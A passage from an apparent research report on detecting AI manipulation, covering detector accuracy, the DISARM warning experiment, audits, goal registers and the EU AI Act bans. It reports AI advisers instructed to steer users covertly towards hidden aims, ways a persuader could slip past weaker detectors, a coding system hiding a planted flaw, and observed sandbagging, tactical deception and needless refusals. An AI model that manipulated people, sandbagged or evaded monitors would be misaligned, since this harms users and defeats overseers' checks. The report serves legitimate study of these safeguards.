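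One attack raised in the discussion would be hard to detect even for a defender as capable as the persuader. The persuader drafts, say, ten replies that any honest person might send and picks the one that most favours its conclusion. No single reply looks odd, but if the persuader does this ten times in a row, someone choosing at random among such replies would make the same picks only once in ten billion conversations. A defender that could draft similar replies and rank them by how strongly they favour the conclusion might notice. A weak detector can't rank them, so it finds ten ordinary messages. Even a perfect ranking would not prove manipulation, because a sincere speaker who believes the conclusion will also keep choosing replies that support it.

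One answer to the sceptics is that a flaw can be easier to check than to find. Davidson's scheme relies on this. The best evidence for it, at least in school mathematics, is that Kirchner and colleagues' small verifiers learned to resist much larger provers. But something has to point the flaw out first, and confirming one flaw is much easier than confirming that there are none. So this answer is a good reason to trust a detector's flags, but a weaker one to trust messages it hasn't flagged.

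In *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, Davidson also describes a form of cross-examination that requires less expertise. Suppose a coding system says it wrote a function in an unusual way to save memory, but an overseer suspects that the real purpose was to plant a security flaw. The overseer gives one copy of the system a version of the task in which the unusual code would be harmless, and a second copy a version in which the code would still create the flaw but memory doesn't matter. If the first copy drops the unusual code, or the second keeps it, the stated reason is probably false. The overseer doesn't need to be the better programmer, but must suspect a particular flaw and be able to rerun the system, neither of which is possible for a detector that only reads a customer's messages.

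A detector does not have to be weak. A developer could fine-tune a copy of the persuader to look for a single technique, which would close most of the knowledge gap between detector and persuader. But the copy would cost about as much to run as the persuader, and it would bring back the risk of collusion that Davidson hoped to reduce by using small detectors. Greater capability also may not be enough. Srivastav and colleagues found that neither more capable models nor reasoning models solved open-world detection, where the possible techniques are not all known in advance.

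A detector that is less capable than the persuader will miss manipulation that takes expertise to see, but that gap alone doesn't stop it from catching a crude threat.

### Topics without known answers

Davidson's scheme depends on claims whose truth the developers already know, so a commenter on his post asked about philosophy, where developers have no list of true and false claims and people have no clear account of which arguments are good and which are manipulative. The commenter worried that philosophy might have its own deceptive tactics, which training on science and history would not reveal, and that developers couldn't train on philosophy directly.

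Another commenter shares the concern but thinks the scheme could still help. The commenter says the default is to teach AI systems to imitate human reasoning, either by predicting what people would write or by producing arguments that people find good. One of the few ways to do better, in the commenter's view, is to identify habits of reasoning that work where answers are known and apply them where answers are unknown. Recognizing how arguments mislead people is one such habit. For example, someone who has learned on settled questions to notice when a word changes meaning partway through an argument can notice the same thing in an argument about free will. The commenter suggests that this kind of transfer may underlie all human ability to reason about philosophy.

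The first commenter replies that philosophical reasoning may partly differ in kind from empirical reasoning. In that case, the transferred habits would help but leave out something important. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a series of brief online posts, Dai argues that defending against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it works. Dai thinks this could take decades, judging by the pace of comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics.

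A detector doesn't need a theory of philosophy to flag a threat or an invented expert in an argument about ethics, so the objection doesn't apply to many techniques. It does undermine Davidson's likelihood ratios, which nobody can calculate without known answers. It also undermines any assurance that a philosophical argument is free of manipulation. The same problem arises outside academic questions. The widow may be wondering whether closing the line would be disloyal, which is a question with no known answer.

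Other claims become true or false only when people act on them. Linch gives the example of persuading generals that all the other generals support a coup. If enough generals believe it, it becomes true. Developers could not have put that claim on the true list or the false list beforehand.

### If persuasion exceeds human levels

The gap in ability would matter more if persuaders became better than any human. Linch, writing for Forethought, argues that AI persuasion can go well beyond the best human level and is reasonably likely to do so in the near future. To meet Linch's standard, a system must be meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions, such as one substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton and at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai. It does not have to produce hypnotic messages or irresistible arguments.

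Besides the laboratory contests with expert persuaders, Linch cites evidence that brief chats with AI systems have reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for months. But industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the usual rate for office work, much more slowly than software engineers have. If AI could already do much of a salesperson's job at a professional level, one would expect adoption in sales to be closer to that in software. Since drafting most of the article, Linch has also come to think that superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research.

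Others doubt that AI can become much more persuasive than the best humans. Skill ceilings tend to be highest in domains with clear formal rules, such as chess, while persuasion happens in noisy social situations where people resist it. But an AI may not need superhuman skill to have more influence than any human. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that evolution should have made people hard to sway in short exchanges with strangers they don't trust. Friends and partners probably have far more influence, limited mainly by the time one person can spend with another. An AI companion could spend that time with millions of people at once.

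A detector for persuasion beyond human levels would be hard to train. Human writing would contain few examples, so developers would have to produce them with a trained persuader, as Davidson proposes. Developers could not rely on readers to label the examples, because people whose beliefs have shifted typically construct a justification afterwards, if they notice the shift at all, according to the VUB article. They would instead have to measure effects, perhaps by comparing people who talked to the persuader with similar people who did not, and then judge whether the persuader's reasons could justify the difference. To judge that, they or their detector would need to understand the subject about as well as the persuader does.

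Linch counts sustained relationships and movement-building as persuasion, so a detector would have to follow influence over months and across many people, not just read one message at a time. Most of those people would each receive only a small, innocent-looking part of that influence.

Davidson doubts that his scheme would reach this far, but he thinks its failure could be useful. If a persuader reliably changed people's minds in the laboratory and no analyser could explain how in terms people could check, developers would at least have a warning before releasing anything like it.

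## The case for detectors as one safeguard among several

A detector that misses some manipulation can be worth running if its flags prompt closer review and other safeguards cover what it misses. People who hold this third position accept much of the sceptics' case. Srivastav and colleagues, whose results support the sceptics, conclude that developers and regulators may have to combine training changes, monitoring of live systems, audits and governance. Even Davidson, in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, recommends his scheme only as part of a "portfolio of approaches".

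Supporters of this view accept that detectors cannot prove a system is not manipulating people, so a month without flags would not rule out manipulation by the phone company's assistant.

On this view, detectors are still useful for screening, deterrence and evidence. Screening means choosing which of a million messages a person should read first. Deterrence can work even with a weak detector, because a company's assistant tends to repeat itself. Suppose a detector catches only 20% of guilt trips, and an assistant tries one on 20 customers. The chance of at least one flag is about 99% if the misses are independent of each other. Often they won't be, because wording that gets past a detector once will probably get past it again.

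A flag is also evidence, because it points to a named technique in a saved message. If a system trained not to manipulate starts doing so after release, Davidson would record the flags as evidence that the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

### An experiment with warnings

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings protect people while they are talking to a manipulative AI adviser. The researchers analysed results from 488 US adults. Each participant rated how true eight statements were, on a scale from 0 to 100, then chose one to discuss from those they had rated low and felt least sure about. They sent the adviser seven to ten messages and rated the statement again. The adviser ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the researchers had instructed it to steer people towards a harmful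 aim without revealing that it had one. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

The researchers randomly assigned 250 participants to an ordinary chat window and 238 to DISARM, an interface that adds warnings. After the adviser's third reply, DISARM warned participants that the chatbot could be manipulative and showed them a short tutorial. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure it used as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might affect them and the hidden aim it might serve. A separate summary counted the flagged replies, tactics and aims across the conversation.

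Participants moved an average of 15.3 points towards the adviser's aim without warnings and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. The warned group also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale) and judged the adviser less ethical and less reliable. The warnings reduced participants' intention to act on the advice too, but by less than they lowered opinions of the adviser.

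Few participants confronted the adviser. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from the group with warnings and found that about 40% showed no resistance and fewer than 5% challenged the adviser's motives. People who went along with the adviser more often also tended to move further towards its aim, but this doesn't show that arguing protects anyone, because people who are hard to persuade may argue more.

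Participants saw all the features together, so the experiment cannot show which ones helped. The opening notice might have accounted for much of the benefit, and displaying it doesn't require a detector. Every participant talked to a manipulative adviser, so the results don't show how much good advice people would reject because of false warnings. Finally, each person had only one conversation and could not leave it early. Smith and colleagues worry that a warning system could become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system when they would be better off stopping.

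### Where the warnings came from

DISARM's warnings came from the adviser's own plans, not from a detector. Before each reply, the adviser made a plan that named at most one tactic and one hidden aim. The researchers chose this design so they could study the warnings separately from any detector's accuracy. A customer of the phone company would not have access to these plans, so a detector would have to infer the tactic from the conversation.

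Smith and colleagues tried to build a classifier that could do this, and abandoned it after a pilot. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, and a language model labelled them as well. The team then compared the labels using kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people each flag half of 100 messages. If they flagged at random, they would agree on about 50. If they agree on 55, kappa is (0.55 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.10.

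The language model's kappa with the two researchers was between 0.01 and 0.11, so it agreed with them barely more often than chance would predict. The researchers' kappa with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49, which in the same example would mean agreeing on 68 to 74 messages. So part of the problem is that people disagree about which replies use which tactics. But a classifier about as good as either researcher should have scored well above 0.11.

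The main experiment suggests that accurate warnings help people, at least over a single conversation, but it doesn't show that a detector can supply them. The pilot gives reason to doubt that one can, although it tested only one classifier on a small sample.

Detectors trained for a narrower job do better. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to recognise when a company's assistant uses something a customer has disclosed, such as money trouble, to push an option. On a test where half the replies were exploitative, the best model was right 79% of the time from the reply alone, while LLM judges averaged at most 62%. That is far better than the DISARM pilot, but we can't infer from Smith and colleagues' results how people would react to warnings that are wrong about a fifth of the time.

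### What the other safeguards add

**Registering goals.** Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require companies to register the commercial goals they give their assistants. A conversation may show that an assistant is pushing a product without showing whether the company told it to. When the researchers instructed assistants to hide their goals, detectors were barely better than guessing at identifying whether a company's goal lay behind a push. Their AUROC was 53% on models that were not in the training data, where guessing would score 50%. With a register, an investigator could look up the company's goals. If the phone company had registered the goal of keeping customers on paid plans, anyone reviewing the widow's conversation would know why the assistant offered to keep the number for £5 a month.

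A company could still lie, or describe its goal so blandly that the entry is useless. It might also have no written goal to register and instead reward the assistant in training for every customer who stays. A register would therefore need to cover training rewards as well as instructions. An empty entry also would not prove that an assistant is neutral. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the nine open-source models steered customers towards the option under test in about 14% of replies even when they had no goal, compared with 54% when they had an open one.

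**Human review.** A person who investigates a flagged conversation can learn things that aren't in the text. In the widow's case, a reviewer could check whether the free download existed and whether the company had any basis for saying that most widows regret closing the line. This information probably matters more than human judgement. In Jiang and colleagues' study, two people judged whether a company's goal lay behind the replies in a sample of 50, which included replies from assistants told to hide such a goal. Without seeing the assistants' instructions, they were right 56% and 66% of the time.

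Reviewers also have limited time. Jiang and colleagues recommend human review, or a lower threshold for flagging, when a customer mentions distress or money worries. For the open-source models, their detectors missed between 15% and 29% of exploitative replies to customers who disclosed a vulnerability, compared with 8% to 16% for matched customers who said the opposite. This may be because comforting and exploitative sentences share many words.

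**Random audits.** A reviewer who reads only flagged messages never learns what the detector is missing. In a random audit, investigators choose messages whether or not the detector flagged them and examine each one in depth. They might read the assistant's instructions, rerun the conversation with some details changed and ask the customer what happened. If a share *p* of messages is manipulative and investigators check *n* of them, then:

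chance of including at least one case = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of messages are manipulative, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% are, the chance is under 10%. For a 95% chance, investigators would need to check about 300 messages at the 1% rate and 3,000 at the 0.1% rate. These figures assume that investigators recognise every manipulative message they check. If they recognise only 70% of them, the 63% chance drops to about 50%.

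A clean result also doesn't rule out a lot of manipulation. If investigators thoroughly check 3,000 messages and find nothing, they can be fairly confident that less than 0.1% of messages are manipulative. But an assistant that sends a million messages a day could still be sending hundreds of manipulative ones.

Even an unreliable detector can make this search much more efficient. The invented detector from the start of the report catches 80% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones. If 0.1% of all messages are manipulative, about 2% of flagged messages are. A sample of 100 flagged messages would then have an 86% chance of including at least one manipulative message, compared with less than 10% for 100 messages chosen at random.

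That advantage disappears for techniques the detector can't recognise, because messages that use them are no more likely than harmless ones to be flagged. Investigators therefore need to split their time between flagged messages and randomly chosen ones. Statistical tests across many conversations could also pick up patterns that no single message shows.

### Who would depend on detection

Jiang and colleagues name three possible users of a detector: a platform that hosts many companies' assistants, a browser extension that works for the customer, and a consumer-protection body reading transcripts from complaints. The customer would depend on the detector most, because she can't see the assistant's instructions or other people's conversations and may have no other protection if the detector misses something. A platform can check instructions and registered goals, and a consumer body already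 has a complaint to start from, so both could manage with a detector that would be too unreliable for her.

AI developers might also use detectors to test a system before release, and some might train the system against them. However, a company's safety policy may focus on something a detector doesn't measure. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. The framework sets a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The company reviews the evidence that a model is safe before releasing one that reaches this threshold.

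That threshold is about how well a model can manipulate people, while a detector counts how often the model appears to try. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants, in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. A developer would therefore need experiments with people as well as a detector.

### The EU ban on manipulation

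The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a practice is illegal only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
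3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the techniques, the distorted behaviour and the harm. It does not require intent, so it can apply, for instance, to a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data. It does not apply to incidental manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions. The Guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

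A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same requirements of distorted behaviour and significant harm.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that these conditions are hard to meet, and some are quite subjective. If the widow's phone company operated in the EU, the pressing reply might well count as a manipulative technique that changed her decision. But £5 a month is unlikely to be significant harm to one customer. Regulators can consider how widespread a practice is and how vulnerable its targets are, so they would have a stronger case if the assistant did the same to thousands of bereaved people. The second ban might not help her, because bereavement is not on its list, although poverty could qualify.

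The bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. National authorities are responsible for enforcing them, and the maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions.

The Commission gained separate powers over general-purpose AI models in August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In an early test of the Act, which does not concern manipulation, the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

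### Whether a ban needs a detector

Srivastav and colleagues argue that bans like these depend on reliable detection of manipulation, which current methods can't provide. If an authority can't find illegal messages among millions of legal ones, companies have little reason to fear it. A company that wants to obey the law will also struggle to check its own assistant. In their view, the prohibitions will remain unenforceable until regulators specify what reliable detection would look like in practice.

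One reply is that investigators can use evidence other than conversations. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. The Act also protects people who report violations and lets the Commission request documents from developers of general-purpose models. Because the ban covers techniques with either a distorting aim or a distorting effect, an instruction to exploit customers' grief could be strong evidence even if no classifier flagged the resulting messages. Sales records could help show the effect. Competition authorities similarly use emails and insiders' accounts to prove price-fixing, since prices alone are rarely enough. A text detector could not prove a violation by itself, because a message doesn't show whether anyone suffered significant harm.

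The problem with this reply is that investigators first need a reason to request a company's records. Complaints will often fail to provide one, because people may not notice that they have been manipulated. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds of people choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. Internal documents may not help either if an assistant learned to manipulate in training without anyone asking it to.

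Srivastav and colleagues are right that regulators would struggle to police manipulation across millions of conversations, but regulators might still be able to enforce the ban in some cases. Even an unreliable detector could give investigators a reason to look at a particular company, and they could then find proof in its instructions, test results and sales records.

Detectors could also make enforcement harder. The ban excludes incidental manipulation when a provider has taken appropriate precautions, so a provider might install a weak detector and cite it as a precaution. Before accepting that defence, an authority would need to know how much manipulation the detector misses and what the provider did about the messages it flagged.

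## How many techniques detectors can cover, and at what cost in false alarms

A set of narrow detectors can only catch techniques that somebody has listed, and each added detector produces more false alarms. The useful size of the set depends on how many techniques there are to cover and how rarely each detector flags a harmless message.

### Why lists of techniques differ

Researchers have published many lists of manipulation techniques, which vary in length and content. One of the most widely used comes from SemEval 2023 Task 3, a contest in which research teams tested their software on the same news articles. The list has 23 persuasion techniques in six groups, including name-calling and whataboutism. According to *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), researchers extended the list to 25 in 2025, when they applied it to parliamentary debates and social media. A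 related list that also covers images has 22 techniques.

Lists made for conversation are quite different. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) labels film dialogue with 11 techniques, including feigning innocence, playing the victim and intimidation. It also lists five vulnerabilities a manipulator might target, such as low self-esteem. *CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) lists a separate set of 11 techniques for courtrooms. For AI systems, Srivastav and colleagues use ten broad categories, while *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 strategies: six that distort information, five that work on emotions and four that conceal the system's aims, for example behind a feigned concession.

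The pressing reply to the widow shows how poorly the lists line up. These are the nearest labels for two of its lines:

| List | Size | "he's gone for good" | "Most widows tell us they regret doing this so soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2023 | 23 | Loaded language | Appeal to popularity |
| Wang and colleagues | 11 | Persuasion or seduction | Persuasion or seduction |
| Srivastav and colleagues | 10 | Emotional manipulation | Simulated consensus |
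| Yue and colleagues | 15 | Emotional blackmail | Fabrication, if untrue |

One reason for the differences is that some lists use broader entries than others. Srivastav and colleagues define emotional manipulation to include fear, guilt, urgency and false friendship, while Yue and colleagues list false urgency, dependency and emotional blackmail separately. Anyone can change a list's length by splitting or merging entries. Entries also overlap. For example, an invented claim that most doctors recommend a pill is a fabrication, an appeal to authority and an appeal to popularity.

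The lists also serve different purposes. The SemEval list covers persuasion in general, so it includes slogans, repetition and appeals to values, which an honest campaigner might also use. A detector could identify slogans perfectly and still give a reviewer little evidence of manipulation. Srivastav and colleagues' categories include insecure computer code and needless refusals, which few people would call persuasion techniques.

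A set of detectors chosen for one country may suit another badly because of cultural differences. Yue and colleagues caution that emotional vulnerabilities and conversational norms depend on culture and language, and their own scenarios exist only in Chinese and English. Srivastav and colleagues cite an analysis of studies from 22 countries, which found that emotional appeals often persuaded people more than reasoned ones did, particularly in collectivist societies.

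For these reasons, no count of "all techniques" exists, and a longer list isn't necessarily more complete. A more useful figure would be the share of manipulative messages that match at least one entry. To measure it, labellers would have to judge whether each message was manipulative before seeing any list, then count the manipulative messages that matched nothing on it. Wang and colleagues asked their annotators about manipulation first and techniques second, but they had selected the dialogues using stock phrases and a classifier, which probably favoured familiar techniques.

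A detector may also fail to recognise a technique that is on its list. In *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues built a detector for all 23 SemEval techniques. Its F1 on English news was 41% when every label was weighted equally, but only 22% when every technique was weighted equally, which means it did much worse on the rare techniques. The English training articles contained only 19 of the 23 techniques, so the researchers trained the detector on French articles translated into English.

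People also find techniques hard to tell apart. When Sheshanarayana and colleagues independently labelled 100 courtroom dialogues, their agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative had a kappa of 0.68. Their agreement on which techniques it used was 0.41 on a similar measure. Their best system was 73% accurate at detecting manipulation and 26% accurate at identifying the techniques.

### Detecting ten kinds of hidden intention

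The fullest evidence on how detection suffers when nobody knows which technique to look for comes from Srivastav and colleagues. Their ten categories are:

- deliberate vagueness
- false authority
- excessive caution
- invented consensus
- unsafe code
- covert advertising
- political slant
- reinforcing what the user already believes
- emotional manipulation
- disinformation

The researchers tried five prompts per category on three publicly available models to show that all ten categories occur in practice. Every model produced at least one example. The prompts were likely to bring out the behaviour, and one addressed the model as a licensed pharmacist, so the result doesn't show how common any category is.

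The main tests used 400 prompts per category, 4,000 in all, and two small language models answered them. Hidden instructions made the models manipulate on one topic and answer normally otherwise. In the false authority category, for example, a model invented credentials only when the question was about law or, in a second version, about science. Half of the answers were manipulative. Three annotators checked 40 answers in each category, and their majority verdict matched the intended label between 87.5% and 100% of the time.

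The researchers first trained one simple classifier per category of manipulation. Each received an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and learned to separate manipulative answers from normal ones. The classifiers were very accurate on topics they had trained on, but most failed when the same kind of manipulation appeared on a new topic. For several categories, F1 fell below 0.15, which means the classifier caught under about 8% of the manipulative answers, since the test on new topics contained no normal ones. The classifiers also flagged many normal answers that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

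The training data made this failure likely. If every invented credential appears in an answer about law, a classifier can score well just by recognising legal topics. Collecting examples from dozens of topics would make that shortcut less useful, but a classifier trained on realistic data can still fail. Meguellati and colleagues trained a model on news articles to separate persuasive sentences from neutral ones, then tested it on Australian political advertisements. It was right 59% of the time, barely better than calling every sentence persuasive. When they trained the same model on advertisements, it was right 82% of the time.

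**LLM judges.** Srivastav and colleagues then tested ten LLM judges. When the prompt described the one category to look for, the judges' average F1 ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. When the prompt only asked in general terms whether an answer was manipulative, the range was 0.57 to 0.79. The researchers also tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, and gave it and two of the original judges a prompt describing all ten categories at once:

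| Judge | Categories described | False positive rate | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The right one | 10% | 12% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten | 29% | 9% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 19% | 20% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | The right one | 11% | 18% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten | 21% | 18% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 10% | 27% | 0.75 |
| o3 | The right one | 10% | 22% | 0.81 |
| o3 | All ten | 13% | 33% | 0.71 |
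| o3 | None | 3% | 52% | 0.57 |

Describing all ten categories helped the judges catch more manipulation than describing none, but it also led them to flag more harmless answers. GPT-4.1 flagged 88% of the harmless answers in the political test. With no categories described, OpenAI's o3 flagged very little and missed more than half of the manipulation, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but flagged 66% of harmless answers.

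Error rates differ widely between categories, which the averages don't show. Given the right description, GPT-4.1 made no errors in identifying invented consensus. With no description, GPT-5.4 missed 7% of answers with invented consensus but more than 99% of the deliberately vague ones, perhaps because vagueness looks like ordinary caution. Leaving out the vague answers would lower its average miss rate from 27% to 19%.

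False alarms were most common for unsafe code, where GPT-4.1 flagged 34% of the supposedly secure answers even when given the right description. Some of those flags may have been correct. The annotators agreed least in that category, and the small models may have written insecure code without being told to.

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't close the gap, but their evidence is fairly thin. With no categories described, GPT-5.4 had about half the false positive rate of GPT-4.1 and a somewhat higher miss rate. That could simply mean that GPT-5.4 requires more evidence before it flags anything. GPT-5.4 is also no longer a leading model. The results for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are stronger evidence. These models had no consistent advantage, and when the researchers read the reasoning of one, QwQ-32B, they found that it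 often explained manipulative answers away as harmless.

### What the tests leave out

All the manipulation in the tests was overt and fitted into a single reply, which made it easier to detect. Real manipulation may be subtler and build up over a conversation, so Srivastav and colleagues expect detectors to do worse in real use. In the four-turn dialogues that Yue and colleagues studied, dependency and emotional blackmail appeared mainly in the later turns.

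In other respects the tests were harsh, because each answer had a label for only one category. If an answer contained flattery or appeals to guilt but no false credentials, a judge that flagged it for those reasons was right, but the scoring counted the flag as an error. This may explain some of the false alarms when the judges weren't given a category to look for, but not the misses, since the missed answers did contain the manipulation.

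The judges also had no training for the task. A developer who fine-tuned ten narrow detectors on varied examples might get considerably better results, at least on familiar material. Fine-tuned detectors can do worse on unfamiliar material. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which BERT, a small language model, generalised poorly after fine-tuning, while untrained LLM judges kept their accuracy across different kinds of text. Jiang and colleagues' trained detectors likewise did worse on a vulnerability missing from their training data.

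### The cost of adding detectors

Suppose a company runs *k* detectors on every message, and each one wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless messages. If their errors are independent, a harmless message gets past one detector with probability 1 − *f* and past all of them with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Therefore:

chance that a harmless message is flagged = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Ten detectors with a false positive rate of 1% each would together flag about 10% of harmless messages. A set of 23 detectors, one for each SemEval technique, would flag 21%, and a hundred detectors would flag 63%. To keep the total at 1%, each of ten detectors would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, and each of a hundred would need about 0.01%. The company could reach these rates by raising every detector's threshold, but the detectors would then miss more manipulation.

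In practice, the detectors' errors won't be independent. Ten detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages will together flag anywhere from 1% of them, if all ten flag the same messages, to 10%, if no two flag the same message. With a hundred such detectors, the upper limit is 100%.

Real detectors probably share some of their errors, because certain phrases look suspicious in several ways. The model that Meguellati and colleagues trained on advertisements gave "Have a great day!" a score of 0.91 for persuasion. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to mistake swearing for manipulation. If five detectors flag the same pleasantry, a reviewer still has only one message to read. But pleasantries appear in a large share of customer-service messages, so even a shared error of this kind could cause many false alarms.

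If ten detectors each had GPT-4.1's 10% false positive rate and made errors independently, together they would flag 65% of harmless messages. The single GPT-4.1 judge with all ten descriptions flagged 29%. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured the 10% rate separately on each category's own harmless answers. A detector for unsafe code would presumably flag few messages about phone bills, so ten detectors may flag fewer than 65%.

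Detectors for rare techniques produce the most false alarms for each message they correctly flag. Suppose a technique appears in one message in 10,000, and its detector has a recall of 88% and a false positive rate of 1%. In a million messages, it would catch 88 of the 100 that use the technique and wrongly flag almost 10,000 others. Before adding a detector, a developer should compare its false positive rate with the prevalence of that technique, because using the higher prevalence of manipulation in general can make a poor detector look worthwhile.

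### When manipulation is rare

Even one good detector produces mostly false alarms if there is little manipulation to find. GPT-4.1 had a recall *r* of 88% and a false positive rate *f* of 10% when it knew which category to look for. The precision formula introduced earlier, an application of Bayes' rule, shows what these rates mean at different values of the prevalence *p*. Half of the flags are right when the correct ones, *rp*, are as common as the false ones, *f*(1 − *p*), which happens when *f* = *rp* / (1 − *p*). With a recall of 88%, the results are:

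| Prevalence | Precision if the false positive rate is 10% | False positive rate at which half the flags are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 88% |
| 10% | 49% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 32% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

If 1% of messages were manipulative, a million messages would produce 8,800 correct flags and 99,000 false ones. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need about 1,800 hours. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.9% would reduce the number of false flags to about the same as the number of correct ones.

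Some detectors may already be that precise. In the test for invented consensus, GPT-4.1 flagged none of the 200 harmless answers. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless answers would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 200, so the test can't show that GPT-4.1's false positive rate is below 0.9%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless messages with no false alarms.

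Srivastav and colleagues made the same calculation for all ten judges in two stress tests. In the first, each judge knew which category to look for. On excessive caution, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 99% and a precision of 82% at 50% prevalence. But its false positive rate was 24%, so at 5% prevalence its precision would be only about 18%. Precision fell similarly across categories and judges, except where false positives were close to zero.

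In the second stress test, the judges were given no category to look for, and the researchers compared precision with miss rates at prevalences of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Most judges had low precision, and many also missed a large share of the manipulation. A reviewer relying on such a judge would have to read many harmless flagged messages and could not assume that the unflagged ones were clean.

Low prevalence also changes which judge looks best. With no categories described, o3 had the lowest F1 of the ten judges on the balanced test set. But its published error rates imply a precision of more than 10% at 1% prevalence, compared with about 7% for GPT-5.4, 4% for GPT-4.1 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4. It would still miss half of the manipulation, but it might be the best choice of the four for a company that can review only a few messages.

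These stress tests are calculations that assume a detector's error rates stay the same when the mix of messages changes, which may not be true. A phone company's assistant sends many routine messages, such as the date of the next bill, that a detector might almost never flag. The detector's false positive rate would then be lower than in the tests. By contrast, many messages on a bereavement line would express sincere sympathy, which could raise the rate.

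Prevalence is also uncertain, and it could be high in some services. If the phone company rewards its assistant for every customer who stays, the assistant might manipulate half of the people who try to cancel. About 90% of GPT-4.1's flags would then be right. The overall flag rate would also help identify such an assistant, because GPT-4.1 would flag 49% of its messages, compared with 10% of an honest assistant's, if the false positive rate were the same for both. Low precision is therefore a bigger problem for someone searching for rare cases across many honest services than for an investigator who already suspects one company.

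### Whether a few techniques cause most of the harm

Supporters of narrow detectors can reply that detectors don't need to cover every technique. If a handful of techniques cause most of the harm, a company could build good detectors for those and accept that it will miss the rest. Using fewer detectors would also reduce false alarms.

Frequency data give this reply some support. Meguellati and colleagues report that the five most common SemEval techniques make up about 70% of cases in the news articles, although their published frequencies suggest a figure closer to 61%. Loaded language and name-calling are the most common. "Appeal to time", the technique closest to invented urgency, is the rarest of the 23. That ranking probably reflects the habits of political journalism, and a sales assistant may well use urgency far more often than name-calling.

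Yue and colleagues ran 13 AI models through 1,000 scenarios, producing 13,000 four-turn dialogues. One version of GPT-4o played the user, and another scored each dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of the 15 strategies. Two strategies, denying facts outright and doubling down on a falsehood, never appeared. The researchers suspect that safety training penalises them heavily. Flattering feedback, tactical deception and strategic sandbagging (roughly, feigning weakness) each averaged more than 3. Nine strategies, including the two that never appeared, averaged less than 1.

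However, some of the strategies with the greatest effect were rare. Yue and colleagues also scored how well the simulated user resisted, from 0 for giving in completely to 1 for full independence. They compared 65 average scores, one for each model in each of five types of scenario. Each extra point of faked authority went with a drop of 0.13 in resistance, compared with 0.12 for feint and bait and 0.11 for fabrication. All three strategies were rare. For tactical deception, one of the most common strategies, the drop was 0.01, which chance could explain.

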